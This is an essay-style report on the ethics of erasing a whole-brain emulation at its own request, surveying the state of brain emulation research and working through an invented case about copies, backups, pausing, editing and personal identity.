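# When an emulated person asks to be erased: consent, earlier wishes and the duties of those who run the emulation

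## Emulated persons and what erasing one involves

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to run a human mind as software. Engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model on hardware that supplies it with sights and sounds and carries out its movements. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If it worked, the emulation would have that person's memories and character, and it would run on a machine that somebody else controls. It might one day ask the people in control to erase it.

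In this report, an emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would, and the emulated person is the mind it is supposed to have. The operator is whoever controls the hardware. An instance is a running copy of the person, and a backup is a stored copy that is not running but that the operator could start.

### Scan, model, run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only reproduces the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has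 none. Similarly, a diary-trained chatbot that types "please delete me" is continuing a pattern of text, while an emulation that types it does so for whatever reasons the original brain would have had.

Emulation begins with a scan, which with present methods requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. Modellers then give each neuron an equation and each connection a strength. The map does not contain most of these numbers, so the modellers fit them to recordings of a living brain's activity, take them from the literature or guess. Finally, they connect the running model to a real or simulated body and observe its behaviour.

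Brain emulation has so far got roughly as far as flies. In 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses, and Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model. The model is crude, in that every neuron has the same threshold and time constants, and the strength of a connection is its number of synapses times one constant for the whole brain. Even so, 91% of its 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming were correct, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu.

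In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems joined a brain model of this kind to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had released the code for the brain, which is based on Shiu's published work, but not for the new part, the link to the body. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, finds that only the underlying model's wiring and contact counts come from the map, while everything else is either another model's prediction or a single number assigned to the entire brain.

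A newer map of a male fly, which includes the nerve cord that carries signals to the body, prompted a wave of online stunts in September in which virtual flies played video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find. Most of the demonstrations had no full loop from sensation to movement, and the game-playing fly was, by its maker's own account, overtrained on one track. "We have not uploaded flies", he concludes. He also notes that fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next, and that their wiring provides abilities that the mammalian cortex has to learn. The fly therefore makes emulation look easier than it would be for a person, since much of what would make an emulation *this* person is what she has learned.

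Only tiny parts of mammalian brains have been densely reconstructed. The largest mouse reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 of the brain's 70 million or so neurons. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain with 86 billion neurons, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording every neuron in a living mouse brain is out of reach because light scatters in deep tissue. Modellers would therefore have to infer what human neurons do from what they look like, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

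Newer projects have not changed this situation much. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Unless training also recovers the brain's internal causes, the model will be a simulation in the sense above. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* explains that the company Nectome aims to preserve the fine structure of brains with chemical fixation and cold, but that its procedure can neither keep a brain working nor revive one. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher who had earlier built neural simulations, estimated in 2014 that emulation had a 50% chance of arriving by 2064. Mandelbaum (2022) cites that estimate in *Everything and More*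 and thinks it calls for "a healthy skepticism".

### Whether anyone is there

A request for erasure raises a moral problem only if a person is making it. We therefore assume that a faithful emulation of a human brain is conscious and has the moral standing of a human being. The argument for this premise comes from ethics rather than neuroscience; Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness aside.

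In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy", at first for animals. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is that people should assume an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly, so an emulated mouse would get the protection owed to a mouse. Sandberg's reason is the harm that a mistake could do. He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy proof either way. He told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that even with doubts about whether emulated people feel or deserve rights, "it is better to assume they do".

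Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, without appealing to caution, that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If so, being made of silicon is no reason to give an emulation lower moral status. But this supports the emulation's moral status only if it has the relevant psychology, which is disputed.

Sandberg saw that his principle has awkward consequences. If it is wrong to withdraw life support from a human patient, it is also wrong to shut down the matching emulation, and society might end up with many incurable emulated "patients" who consume resources indefinitely. But by the same analogy, if a human patient has a claim to be allowed to die, the matching emulation has at least the start of such a claim.

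Mandelbaum's first objection is that a copy of the brain's wiring could miss much of the psychology because it leaves out chemistry. A connectome doesn't include serotonin, dopamine, hormones or many neuropeptides, which can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence a whole circuit. They affect every neuron and synapse in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Drugs that cause tranquillity or hallucinations probably do so without changing the connectome. Shiu's fly model treats the neurons that release dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory and leaves out their wider effects.

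His deeper worry is about consciousness. According to two of the leading theories, a mental state is conscious because of what it does. On the higher-order theory, a state is conscious when another thought is about it, and on the global workspace theory, when many parts of the mind can use it. Software could meet either condition. A third theory, which Mandelbaum associates with the philosopher Ned Block, ties consciousness to the particular biological machinery of brains. Block cites experiments in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then points to, but only three or four in total when asked for all twelve. They seem to have consciously seen all the letters without having them all available for report, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that being conscious is the same as being available. Other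 philosophers interpret the experiments differently, and Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious candidate. He adds that someone who rejects it will probably have to look for the mind's functional parts below the level of whole neurons, which would put emulation much further off.

He then considers an emulation that feels nothing. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so this emulation may have no desires, and many theories hold that a creature without desires has no beliefs either. It might then be just a giant calculator, and its request to be erased would not express anyone's wish.

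A model that included the chemistry would answer the first of these doubts, though it would take more data and decades of work, and we can define a "faithful" emulation as one with that level of detail. The biological theory raises a more serious doubt, because if consciousness needs living cells, no amount of extra detail in the software will produce it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, takes no side and assumes only that emulation is likely enough to deserve serious ethical thought.

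Requests to be erased give the operator a further reason to assume that the emulation is conscious. If it feels nothing, neither erasing it nor refusing to do so wrongs it, so an operator who is unsure loses little beyond the running costs by making that assumption. Sandberg's caution alone would not justify this approach, because it favors neither choice when destroying a person who might have recovered is a grave mistake and so is keeping a person in misery. The difficult case is an emulation that is conscious but whose emotional chemistry is wrong, so that what it says no longer matches what it feels. Sandberg expects early scans to produce damaged emulations, and thinks their makers would owe them care.

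### What the operator can do, and the emulated person cannot

An operator has powers over an emulated person that no doctor, jailer or parent has over a human being.

The operator can pause her by stopping an instance while keeping its state. She experiences nothing in the meantime and can resume where she left off, so a pause destroys nothing, though it may be wrong in other ways. The operator can also copy her, which creates two instances that share a past and then begin to lead different lives. Finally, the operator can restore her from a backup. In Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, a character called Shriya dies after taking up parachuting, is restored from a backup five months old, and has to repeat a knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to a video-game character's return to a save point, then considers longer gaps. Losing ten years is worse, and going back to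 a backup made at the age of five looks much more like death.

The operator can also alter her by editing her memories or turning down a mood, possibly without her noticing, and could make her ask to be erased in the same way. The operator can also change her speed. An emulation that runs ten times faster than a brain lives through ten years of subjective time in one calendar year. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accordingly measure an amount of experience by the number of copies and by clock time multiplied by speed. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with everyone else.

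Erasing a state means destroying it so that nobody can resume it. Because an emulated person may have copies and backups, a request for erasure has to specify which states to erase. Deleting one instance an hour after a backup loses only that hour, while deleting every instance and every backup leaves no state from which the person could be resumed.

Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, in which a person is vulnerable if they lack something they need for a good life and can get it only from someone who is free to withhold it. Emulated persons fit this definition better than almost any adult. Anyone with access to the system can change or erase them, and they live on hardware they may not control. Chomanski compares them to very small children, except that they have adult minds and their dependence may never end.

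He is discussing the means of staying alive, but the same is true of the means of dying. An emulated person acts through a body that the operator's software provides, in surroundings that may also be software. What she does there may have no effect on the files that store her state, and the operator can reverse any harm to her simulated body. Even if she could stop her own instance, a backup on another machine would survive, and the operator could start it the next day. She also won't die of old age unless someone has chosen to model aging. Unlike a human life, which ends whatever other people decide, an emulated life could continue for as long as someone pays for the electricity, and ending it completely may require someone else to delete the files.

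That could change if the operator released her, for instance by giving her control of her own hardware. Until then the operator cannot avoid acting, because continuing to run her and stopping are both things the operator does.

### Three verdicts, two grounds

When an emulated person asks to be erased, erasure is forbidden if the operator would wrong someone by carrying it out, permitted if neither erasing nor declining would wrong anyone, and owed if declining would wrong the person who asks. People who argue about assisted death often confuse "permitted" with "owed". The confusion matters more with emulations, because a human being whose doctor declines can usually ask another doctor, whereas an emulated person may have only one operator.

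The reasons for any of these verdicts come from the person's wishes and her welfare. Her wishes include what she says now and what she set down earlier in a directive, which gives instructions for a time when she may be unable to decide or may have changed. Her welfare is how her life is going for her and how it is likely to go. Wishes and welfare often agree, but they conflict when someone wants to die during a misery that would have lifted in a month, or when someone whose life looks dreadful from outside wants to keep living. A reason that is good enough to permit an act does not automatically create a duty to perform it.

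### Ana

Ana is an invented person. She had her brain scanned at 62, while she was dying, and a foundation now runs her at ten times human speed. Before the scan, she signed a directive asking to be erased after one subjective year of severe distress with no remedy in sight.

The foundation copied her three subjective years ago, and two instances, A and B, have existed since then. The only backup is from just before the split. A has been in severe distress for 14 subjective months and asks the foundation to erase every copy, but B wants to go on.

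On the foundation's calendar all of this is very recent.

| Event | Subjective time | Calendar time at ten times speed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup made; A and B split | 3 years ago | about 16 weeks ago |
| A's distress begins | 14 months ago | about 6 weeks ago |
| A's distress has lasted one year | 2 months ago | about 6 days ago |

So the directive's time limit ran out less than a week ago for the foundation's staff and two months ago for A. If they leave her running and take a month to think it over, she will live through ten more months. Counting time can't show whether the directive's other condition, that no remedy is in sight, has been met.

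The case for erasure also differs among the three states. A appears to have both grounds for it, since she wishes to be erased and her life is going badly. B has the same memory of signing the directive but does not wish to be erased. The backup holds Ana as she was about 22 subjective months before A's distress began, and because it is not running, it has no view to consult. A's request covers all three, but theories of personal identity disagree about whether they are one person or several.

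## Finding out what the emulated person is asking for

Instance A has asked the foundation to erase every copy of Ana. The literal meaning is clear enough, but the foundation doesn't know what she hopes to achieve. She may want the distress to stop and see no other way to end it, or she may want to be sure that nobody can ever start her again. If she had said "let me go", even the literal meaning would be unclear, since people say that both when they want to die and when they want to leave.

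An emulated person can ask for more things than a hospital patient can, and several of them involve nobody's death.

| What she might want | What it gives her | What it takes away | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better conditions | Perhaps a life she can bear | Little, unless it only delays a settled wish | Yes |
| An end to her work | Her own time | Income or purpose, if the work supplied them | Yes |
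| Control of her hardware | The power to pause, move or erase herself | The operator's upkeep and protection | Only by taking the hardware back from her |
| A pause | No distress while it lasts | Contact with people she knows, and any say in what happens meanwhile | Yes, while her state survives |
| Return to an earlier state | A life without whatever went wrong since | Everything since the backup | Only if the operator keeps the later state |
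| The end of one instance | No further experience for that instance | Whatever only that instance has lived through | No, though other copies remain |
| Destruction of every copy | An end to the risk that someone runs her again | Any future at all | No |

"Better conditions" includes her speed, which an operator could easily overlook. At her present speed, A waits ten days when a member of staff takes one day to answer a message, and an hour's conversation with a human takes ten hours of her time, most of it silence. If loneliness is a large part of her distress, the foundation could immediately slow her to human speed and see whether that helps.

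Early thinking about the rights of emulations focused mostly on protecting them from being switched off. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* ends with a list of rights that its author first proposed in 2010, including the rights to see one's own source code, to refuse changes to it, to copy or not copy oneself, and not to be shut down against one's will. The list has no right to be shut down on request or to stay off afterwards, unless the last item, "self-determination", covers these. In the talk that the article describes, Sandberg asked when people should pull the plug on an emulation whose existence is not worth experiencing, and whether they should store it indefinitely instead.

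### Partial death

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity. He said emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", in which a person restarted from a backup loses only her memories since the backup was made.

Someone might ask for this deliberately. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines that Shriya, the parachutist, later falls into unrelenting depression and ends her life, hoping that a version of her from before the depression will find a happier way forward. He asks whether that is suicide and leaves the question open. Either way, the depressed Shriya gets the same relief that complete erasure would have given her, but somebody with her earlier memories then wakes up, who doesn't remember the depression and so has learned nothing from it.

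That last point matters for Ana. Returning to her only backup would remove A's 14 bad months and the 22 months before them, which may have been good. If the cause is a fault in the emulation or something the foundation does to her, and nobody has fixed it, the restored Ana could reach the same misery in another 22 months, or about ten weeks on the foundation's calendar. But B started from the same backup and wants to go on, which is some evidence that the misery isn't inevitable. The staff should look for its cause in the differences between A's life and B's before offering A a return to the backup.

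### The argument for always pausing

If A mainly wants the distress to stop, a pause stops it at once. Why would the foundation ever need to erase her?

The most developed version of this argument comes from cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. In *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, Minerva and Sandberg (2017) discuss terminally ill patients who want doctors to end their lives early, while their brains are still in good enough condition to preserve. They argue that patients ask for euthanasia to stop unbearable suffering, and that death is a side effect most of them would gladly avoid. Preservation ends the suffering and leaves some chance of more life.

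Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, sued California in 1990 for the right to be cryonically preserved before the tumour destroyed his brain. He lost. He said "I would not see myself as committing suicide", and Buben (2023), in *Dying to Live*, takes this distinction between preservation and suicide seriously. Buben thinks it is unclear whether the procedure ends a life or pauses it, because nobody knows whether cryonics will work.

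With an emulated person that doubt largely disappears. The operator can check that a pause is reversible by resuming her a minute later. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A pause ends her distress as completely as erasure does.
2. A pause keeps open the chance that someone finds a remedy, and erasure destroys it.
3. So a pause is never worse than erasure and may be much better.

Minerva and Sandberg's rule for early preservation seems to support this. They consider it rational if the good life the patient would give up, divided by the good life she would gain if revival worked, is less than the probability of success. With a 1% chance of ten more good years, a patient should give up at most a tenth of a year. (For 80 more years the limit would be 0.8 of a year, although their manuscript gives eight.) A paused emulation gives up almost nothing, so on this rule almost any chance of a remedy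 would justify keeping her.

But both the rule and the third step of the argument assume that a person who comes back has a life worth living.

### What could happen to a paused person

Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, defines a Trap Situation as one in which someone's life has permanently stopped being worth living and she can no longer choose to end it. Because preservation carries a risk of such a trap and burial doesn't, Story thinks burial is arguably the safer choice. In one of his examples, a company runs uploaded people at a thousand times normal speed and forbids them to end their lives, because their activity earns it money. One of them finds life there unbearably depressing, and she lives through 50,000 years of it during the 50 years that the company keeps their world running.

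Cryonics companies would say that they'd never revive anyone into such a life. Story replies that today's practitioners will probably be dead by the time revival is possible. Ana's foundation is somewhat better placed because it can already run her, but it can't promise what whoever owns its servers in 80 years will do.

Buben doubts that worries about life after revival should change anyone's mind about cryonics, "especially if suicide remains a possibility". An emulated person may well be unable to end her life, since the operator controls both her body and her backups. If so, Buben's reassurance doesn't cover the situation in which people would need it.

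People who work in the field have noticed the danger too. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people involved in preserving human bodies and brains for possible revival. They mention the concern that a person's mind could be run on a system controlled by someone who may not have that person's best interests in mind, though they did not ask respondents about it. They add that this might be more worrying for people who think their emulation would really be them, and 16 of the 22 respondents at least leaned towards thinking that emulation would be genuine revival. They take the concern from Tena Thau, whose *Cryonics for all?* (2020) argues for policies that promote cryonics. Buben cites Thau for a darker version, in which a future society revives people only to use or abuse them. None of these writers is hostile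 to preservation, so it is harder to dismiss the worry as prejudice.

Copying makes the danger worse because anyone who obtains a paused state can start as many instances as the hardware allows, and each would wake up with A's distress.

A might not want to come back even if her custodians were perfectly trustworthy. Minerva and Sandberg's claim about what patients want is about most patients, not all of them. Someone who feels that her life is complete, or who dreads waking up among strangers, doesn't regard death as a side effect. Minerva and Sandberg also describe their procedure as "a radical surrender of control to future generations". Their patients choose that surrender, whereas A would have it forced on her after asking for the opposite.

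The operator also can't settle the matter by pointing out that erasure is irreversible. Minerva and Sandberg face the same objection to ending a patient's life early. They reply that irreversibility doesn't outweigh everything else, because otherwise nobody could have an appendix removed, and this is a fair reply in the case of erasure too.

So the argument for *always* pausing fails. There are still good reasons to pause when the person accepts it, or when the operator needs time to find out what she wants.

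### An illustrative sum

Nobody knows how likely a wrongful restart is, but even a small yearly risk builds up over time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone starts Ana's paused state against her wishes. That person could be a thief, a creditor who takes over the foundation's servers, or a well-meaning researcher. The chance of no wrongful restart in 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. If better security cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one in 100 years would be about 10%.

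Now suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that someone finds a remedy for her distress. The chance of a remedy within 100 years is then about 87%. Both a remedy and a wrongful restart could happen, and it matters which happens first, so comparing 87% with 63% isn't enough. With these odds, the remedy comes first about twice as often. If we count only whichever comes first, a pause is the better choice as long as a wrongful restart would be less than twice as bad as the remedy would be good.

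A wrongful restart could easily be more than twice as bad. Story's 50,000 years of depression would last a thousand times as long as 50 good years after a cure. But a wrongful restart might also last only an afternoon, and enormous benefits are just as easy to imagine. Buben suggests, on the model of Pascal's wager, that the prospect of living indefinitely could justify almost any finite sacrifice. Minerva and Sandberg warn against letting an optimist's estimate of the gain justify preservation at nearly any odds, and a pessimist's estimate of the harm deserves the same caution.

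The sum also leaves out a good deal:

- The odds won't stay constant. If they did, the two-to-one ratio would be the same for a pause of any length. In practice the present staff know Ana and have made promises to her, and their successors will have done neither. That favours a pause with a fixed end over an open-ended one. At 1% a year, ten years carry a risk of just under 10%.
- The two chances may be linked, since the advances that make a cure possible could also make stolen minds cheaper to run.
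- Erasure removes the risk only if no other copy exists, and proving that the data are gone is difficult.
- A cure counts as a benefit in the sum whether or not she wants to return. If she would refuse to come back even in perfect health, the 87% is no argument to put to *her*.

### Editing the distress away

The foundation might offer to change A so that she no longer suffers. Sometimes that would clearly be a cure. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers for emulated animals. If A's trouble were pain from a badly modelled body, the foundation could switch off the pain signal without changing her memories, her values or her opinion of her situation, and she could still ask for erasure afterwards.

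At the other extreme, the foundation could delete the wish to die and leave the distress in place, so that the person would still suffer but no longer ask to be erased.

Most real proposals would fall between these. A reasonable test is whether the edit removes the distress while leaving her able to judge her life for herself and make the same request again. How much else may change seems to be a matter of degree, as it is with imperfect backups. Schwitzgebel says small differences in a backup's personality, values, memories, habits and skills are acceptable, because people change in small ways from day to day, but a backup with huge differences merely resembles the original person. Minerva and Sandberg regard a total loss of memory as similar to death for the person who forgets, though they think some people would still prefer it to dying. If A wants a very large edit, the foundation should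 tell her frankly that the edit may end her and create somebody else.

Deleting A's memories of the past 14 months would in effect be a partial death. She would lose less than if she were restored from the three-year-old backup, but in both cases she would forget the misery and might still be exposed to its cause.

That cause may be a real problem. If A despairs because she works all day for an organization that owns her, an edit that cheers her up would make the arrangement more comfortable for the organization. She might still want the relief, just as some people take antidepressants while stuck in bad jobs, but the foundation ought to offer to change the job first.

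Editing A also leaves the question of erasure open, because the foundation still has to decide what to do with the version of her from before the edit. The cautious approach is to try the edit on a copy, but even if the copy turns out cheerful, A is still in distress. If the foundation edits A directly without saving her old state, nobody can reverse a mistake. If it saves that state, a paused version of A stays on file, and someone could restart her in the same distress.

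### What to ask A

The foundation should first ask A how she wants to spend the time while it considers her request. If it paused her, she would experience no wait, but she couldn't take part in the inquiry. Slowing her to human speed is probably the best default. A month's inquiry would then last only a month for her, she could answer questions without long waits, and the foundation could easily reverse the change.

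Then the staff should ask what she would want if the distress ended tonight. If she would want to live, they should look for a remedy, and pausing the emulation while they look may suit her. If she would still want erasure, treating the distress may be kind but won't meet her request, and they need to understand her other reasons.

They should also ask what would have to change for her life to be better. She may name the work, the isolation, or the fact that strangers can alter her. The foundation can act on the first two directly. The third is a reason to release her. If A controlled her own hardware, she might no longer want to die, or she might make that decision without the foundation's help.

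The staff should ask her whether she would accept a pause, and for how long. If she agrees, they should write down what would justify waking her and what should happen if the time runs out. If she refuses, they need to know why. Someone who fears a wrongful restart might accept a short pause with strong guarantees, but someone who doesn't want to return under any circumstances has already refused a pause on any terms.

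The staff should also tell her about editing and the backup, and explain plainly what each would remove. If she refuses because "that wouldn't be me", she cares about continuing as the person she is now, and the staff should look for remedies that change her less. If she refuses because she doesn't want anyone called Ana to exist, ending A alone won't satisfy her.

Finally, they should ask A whether it would be enough to end her and leave B and the backup alone. If it would, her request concerns only her own life. If A insists on erasing all three, she is also asking the foundation to kill B, who has said that she wants to live.

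## Deciding which copies a request covers

A's request would concern only her own life, however many files it covered, if A, B and the backup were all one person, but if they are different people, she has no more right to ask for B's erasure than B has to ask for hers. The foundation can answer her without a full theory of personal identity, because views that disagree sharply about the moment of copying mostly agree about two instances that have lived apart for three years.

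### One person becomes two

"Identical" can mean exactly similar or one and the same. Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, gives the example of two white billiard balls, which can be exactly similar but are still two balls. A and B were exactly similar when the foundation copied Ana, but there were two of them from the start.

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit discusses a case from the philosopher David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life, but it is hard to say whether he has survived. It would be odd to say that he has died, because people do live on with half a brain, and he would have survived if just one of the transplants had worked. Uzquiano, in *What Matters in Survival*, asks how twice the success could lead to a failure. It would be arbitrary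 to say that he is one of the two, since each has an equal claim. If he is both, they must be the same person as each other, although one can be in pain while the other feels nothing.

Parfit (1993) argues that identity is not what matters in survival. Identity is a one-one relation, so one person can't be identical with two, but what matters need not be one-one. The man's relation to each of the two people contains everything that would have mattered if only one of them had woken up, yet this relation can't be identity. Parfit thinks what matters is that later people carry on someone's memories, intentions and character. He calls this relation R.

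Gustafsson (2017) finds that the argument fails against one natural reading of the claim that identity matters, which requires only that a person be identical with *someone* alive later. He offers a repaired version. David Lewis, whose view Parfit discusses, keeps the claim that identity matters by saying that there were two people all along, who shared their early life and separated at the division. On that account, two people were already living Ana's life before the foundation copied her, though neither could have noticed.

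Whichever of them is right, the copying didn't kill anyone in a sense Ana had reason to fear. She could look forward to both A's life and B's, and each gave her what ordinary survival would have given. But A and B aren't connected to each other in that way. Neither remembers anything the other has done in the last three years, and neither will wake up tomorrow with the other's plans.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a scanner that sends his blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica, but leaves him on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. He can talk to the replica, but the replica feels nothing when Parfit pinches himself, so he accepts that they are two people. Yet he thinks that dying while the replica carries on his life is about as good as surviving.

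This may explain why A wants every copy gone. If B's life is nearly as good as survival for someone who wants to live, someone who doesn't would find it nearly as unwelcome as survival. But the man on Earth will lose only a few days that his replica never shares, whereas A and B have lived apart for three years. Even if B's life matters to A in this way, a reason to care how it goes need not give her any authority to end it. Whether or not we call them the same person, the foundation would end B's life by erasing her, without taking away anything that A now experiences.

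### Three views of erasing one copy

The view most favourable to an operator who wants to delete copies comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Aaronson explores the idea that physics may prevent anyone from copying a human brain exactly, and answers the objection that this would make it acceptable to kill emulations, which anyone can copy. He isn't writing about requests to die. He proposes a principle against the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". Such destruction is worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. He therefore thinks deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, but deleting one copy while another exists is "at worst like property damage", because somebody can restore it.

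Exolymph (2016) quotes a slightly harsher version, in which Aaronson compares deleting five of ten copies of an AI program to assault or a misdemeanour, and objects that ten replicas of a human mind would be ten conscious minds. The objection is a good one, but Aaronson deliberately leaves consciousness out of his principle because he doubts that anyone can settle who has it. We have already assumed that emulated persons are conscious, so his reason doesn't apply here.

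Aaronson's view is most plausible at the moment of copying, when deleting one instance destroys nothing that the other lacks. It stays that plausible only while the copies remain identical. Kent (2019) describes the special conditions this requires in *Replication Ethics*, which considers whether N identical lives are worth N times as much as one life or only as much as one. The computers must be sealed off from the world, and each copy must get the same simulated surroundings and the same string of random numbers. A and B have had different surroundings and conversations since they split, so nobody could restore A from B or from the backup. By Aaronson's own measure, A is therefore no longer a spare, because erasing her would destroy three years of her life that exist nowhere else.

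The staff could easily overlook this, because much less time has passed for them. At ten times human speed, even a copy that they delete after eight hours has lived for 80.

Aaronson's distinction between deleting the last copy and deleting any other also has an odd result. Suppose two operators hold the only two copies of someone, and each deletes one at the same moment. Because each deleted a copy while another existed, by his rule we could charge them with property damage but not murder, even though the person is gone.

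The principle offers little guidance on consent. Aaronson doesn't say who an emulation's "owner" is, and in ordinary speech that could easily mean the company with the servers. If he means the person whose thoughts are being emulated, A may destroy what only she has, but the memories from before the split also belong to B. However, he calls deleting the last copy murder because it deprives society of something irreplaceable. Society loses just as much when the person has asked to be deleted, which may be why he says only "possibly".

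Michael Cerullo, who co-wrote the survey of preservation practitioners, defends a view he calls branching identity, in which a stream of consciousness can divide and continue in both branches. His main evidence comes from patients whose surgeons cut the connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. After the surgery, each half can behave like a separate conscious self. Since either half can continue the person when it is the only one left, he sees no reason why it should stop doing so because the other half also works.

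How long does one branch count as a continuation of the other? Cerullo first proposes that someone's consciousness continues in any later running mind that contains at least half of her psychological structure. Ana's branches, A and B, share at least 62 years of life and have spent three apart, so A shares more than 95% of her years with B. Years are a crude measure of psychological structure, but B surely has more than half of A's. Under this proposal, if the foundation erased A tonight, A's consciousness would continue in B tomorrow, with no memory of the distress. That is hard to believe, and it would mean that A could not cease to exist while B was running.

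Cerullo sees that gaps in time cause problems, so he uses a narrower definition that covers only the instant of copying. After that, he says, the branches have separate experiences and become different selves. He therefore recommends scanning methods that destroy the brain, because a surviving original would still have to die in the ordinary way, even if the upload survived. Under the narrower definition, Ana could have agreed before the split that one branch would end at once, but three years later each branch has to be asked separately.

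Under branching identity, A is no more the real Ana than B is, even if A stayed on the old server and the staff started B on a new one. The foundation therefore can't give A the final say on the grounds that B is only a copy. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends the branching model against this kind of reasoning, which favours whichever successor has the original body. The reasoning is even weaker for two pieces of software that differ only in which server they run on.

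A related idea is that a person is something like a book. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, and that there could then be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* explains how people could divide by distinguishing a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, the printed copies. If Ana is the type, she still exists after A is erased. But the foundation would still have to deal with each copy, because a type doesn't suffer. It was A's distress that prompted the request, and B wants to keep living.

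The remaining view is that each copy is a distinct person from its first moment, and that ending any of them is a death. Ulrich, in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, says that a copy has its own experience of the world from the instant it exists, even though all the copies share a branching point. This view fits A and B well. It fits less well when an engineer moves someone to a new machine by starting a copy there and deleting the old instance a second later. If that deletion is a killing, routine maintenance could kill an emulated person every week, though most of those killed would presumably have agreed to it. The engineer can avoid the problem by pausing the emulated person before the move, so that nobody runs in two places.

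| View | Erasing one copy a second after the split | Erasing A or B after three years | Whose agreement it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | At worst like property damage | Destroys three years that no other copy holds | Unclear, "possibly" the owner's |
| Branching identity, narrower version | Little loss, since the original continues in the other copy | Ends a separate self | The original's before the split, each branch's own afterwards |
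| Separate persons | A death | A death | Each instance's own |

None of these views gives a date on which a duplicate becomes someone whose loss is grave. There probably isn't one, just as there is no day on which a friendship becomes old, and the foundation doesn't need one for A and B.

### Each instance decides for itself

These considerations support the rule that an instance can give up only its own continuation. A may ask the foundation to erase her, but she can't ask it to erase B. B can't require A to go on living, whether because B would miss her or because B thinks she would have held out in A's place.

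The main argument for limiting a request to the copy that makes it is that this leaves the decision to whoever will live the life or lose it. A second argument is that if one copy's request could cover all of them, an operator who wanted to get rid of Ana would need to wear down only one copy. Letting the copies vote would be no safer, because the foundation could make ten more copies of A, and B would lose by eleven to one.

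A may want B erased too because she fears that B will end up in the same misery, since both started from the same state. She may be right, and the foundation should pass on her warning, but B can decide to take the chance. A may also dislike someone else having all her memories up to three years ago. But they are B's memories too, and people don't gain a right to end someone's life because that person knows their secrets.

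Short-lived copies raise a harder objection. Suppose an emulated woman copies herself at nine in the morning to do her accounts, on the understanding that the copy will end at six. The copy remembers agreeing to this, but at six she says she would rather not end. Under the rule, the operator must let her go on. But she made the agreement herself, with full knowledge, and on Parfit's view she has little to fear, since the original will carry on her life with only nine hours missing. If agreements like this don't bind, nobody can safely make a temporary copy.

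I think the rule should stand even here. If the copy still agrees at six, the rule permits her ending and there is no problem. It makes a difference only when someone is saying that she wants to live, and nine hours is a weak reason to ignore her. The cost is that anyone who makes a temporary copy may end up responsible for a permanent second person. That is a cost worth knowing about in the morning. A reader who thinks that the nine-o'clock promise does bind can still accept the rule for A and B, who made no such promise about each other. (Ana's directive, signed before the scan, raises a separate question about how far earlier wishes bind later selves.)

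### A backup has no wishes yet

The backup can't take part in any of this, and the question is whether it is anybody at all.

*Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity* gives arguments for and against the view that a robot called Robby ceases to exist when he is switched off. If Robby is his running software, he does cease to exist. But people in deep sleep are still people, even though they aren't thinking or acting, because they keep the capacity to do so. Robby keeps that capacity too, so being off may be like being asleep.

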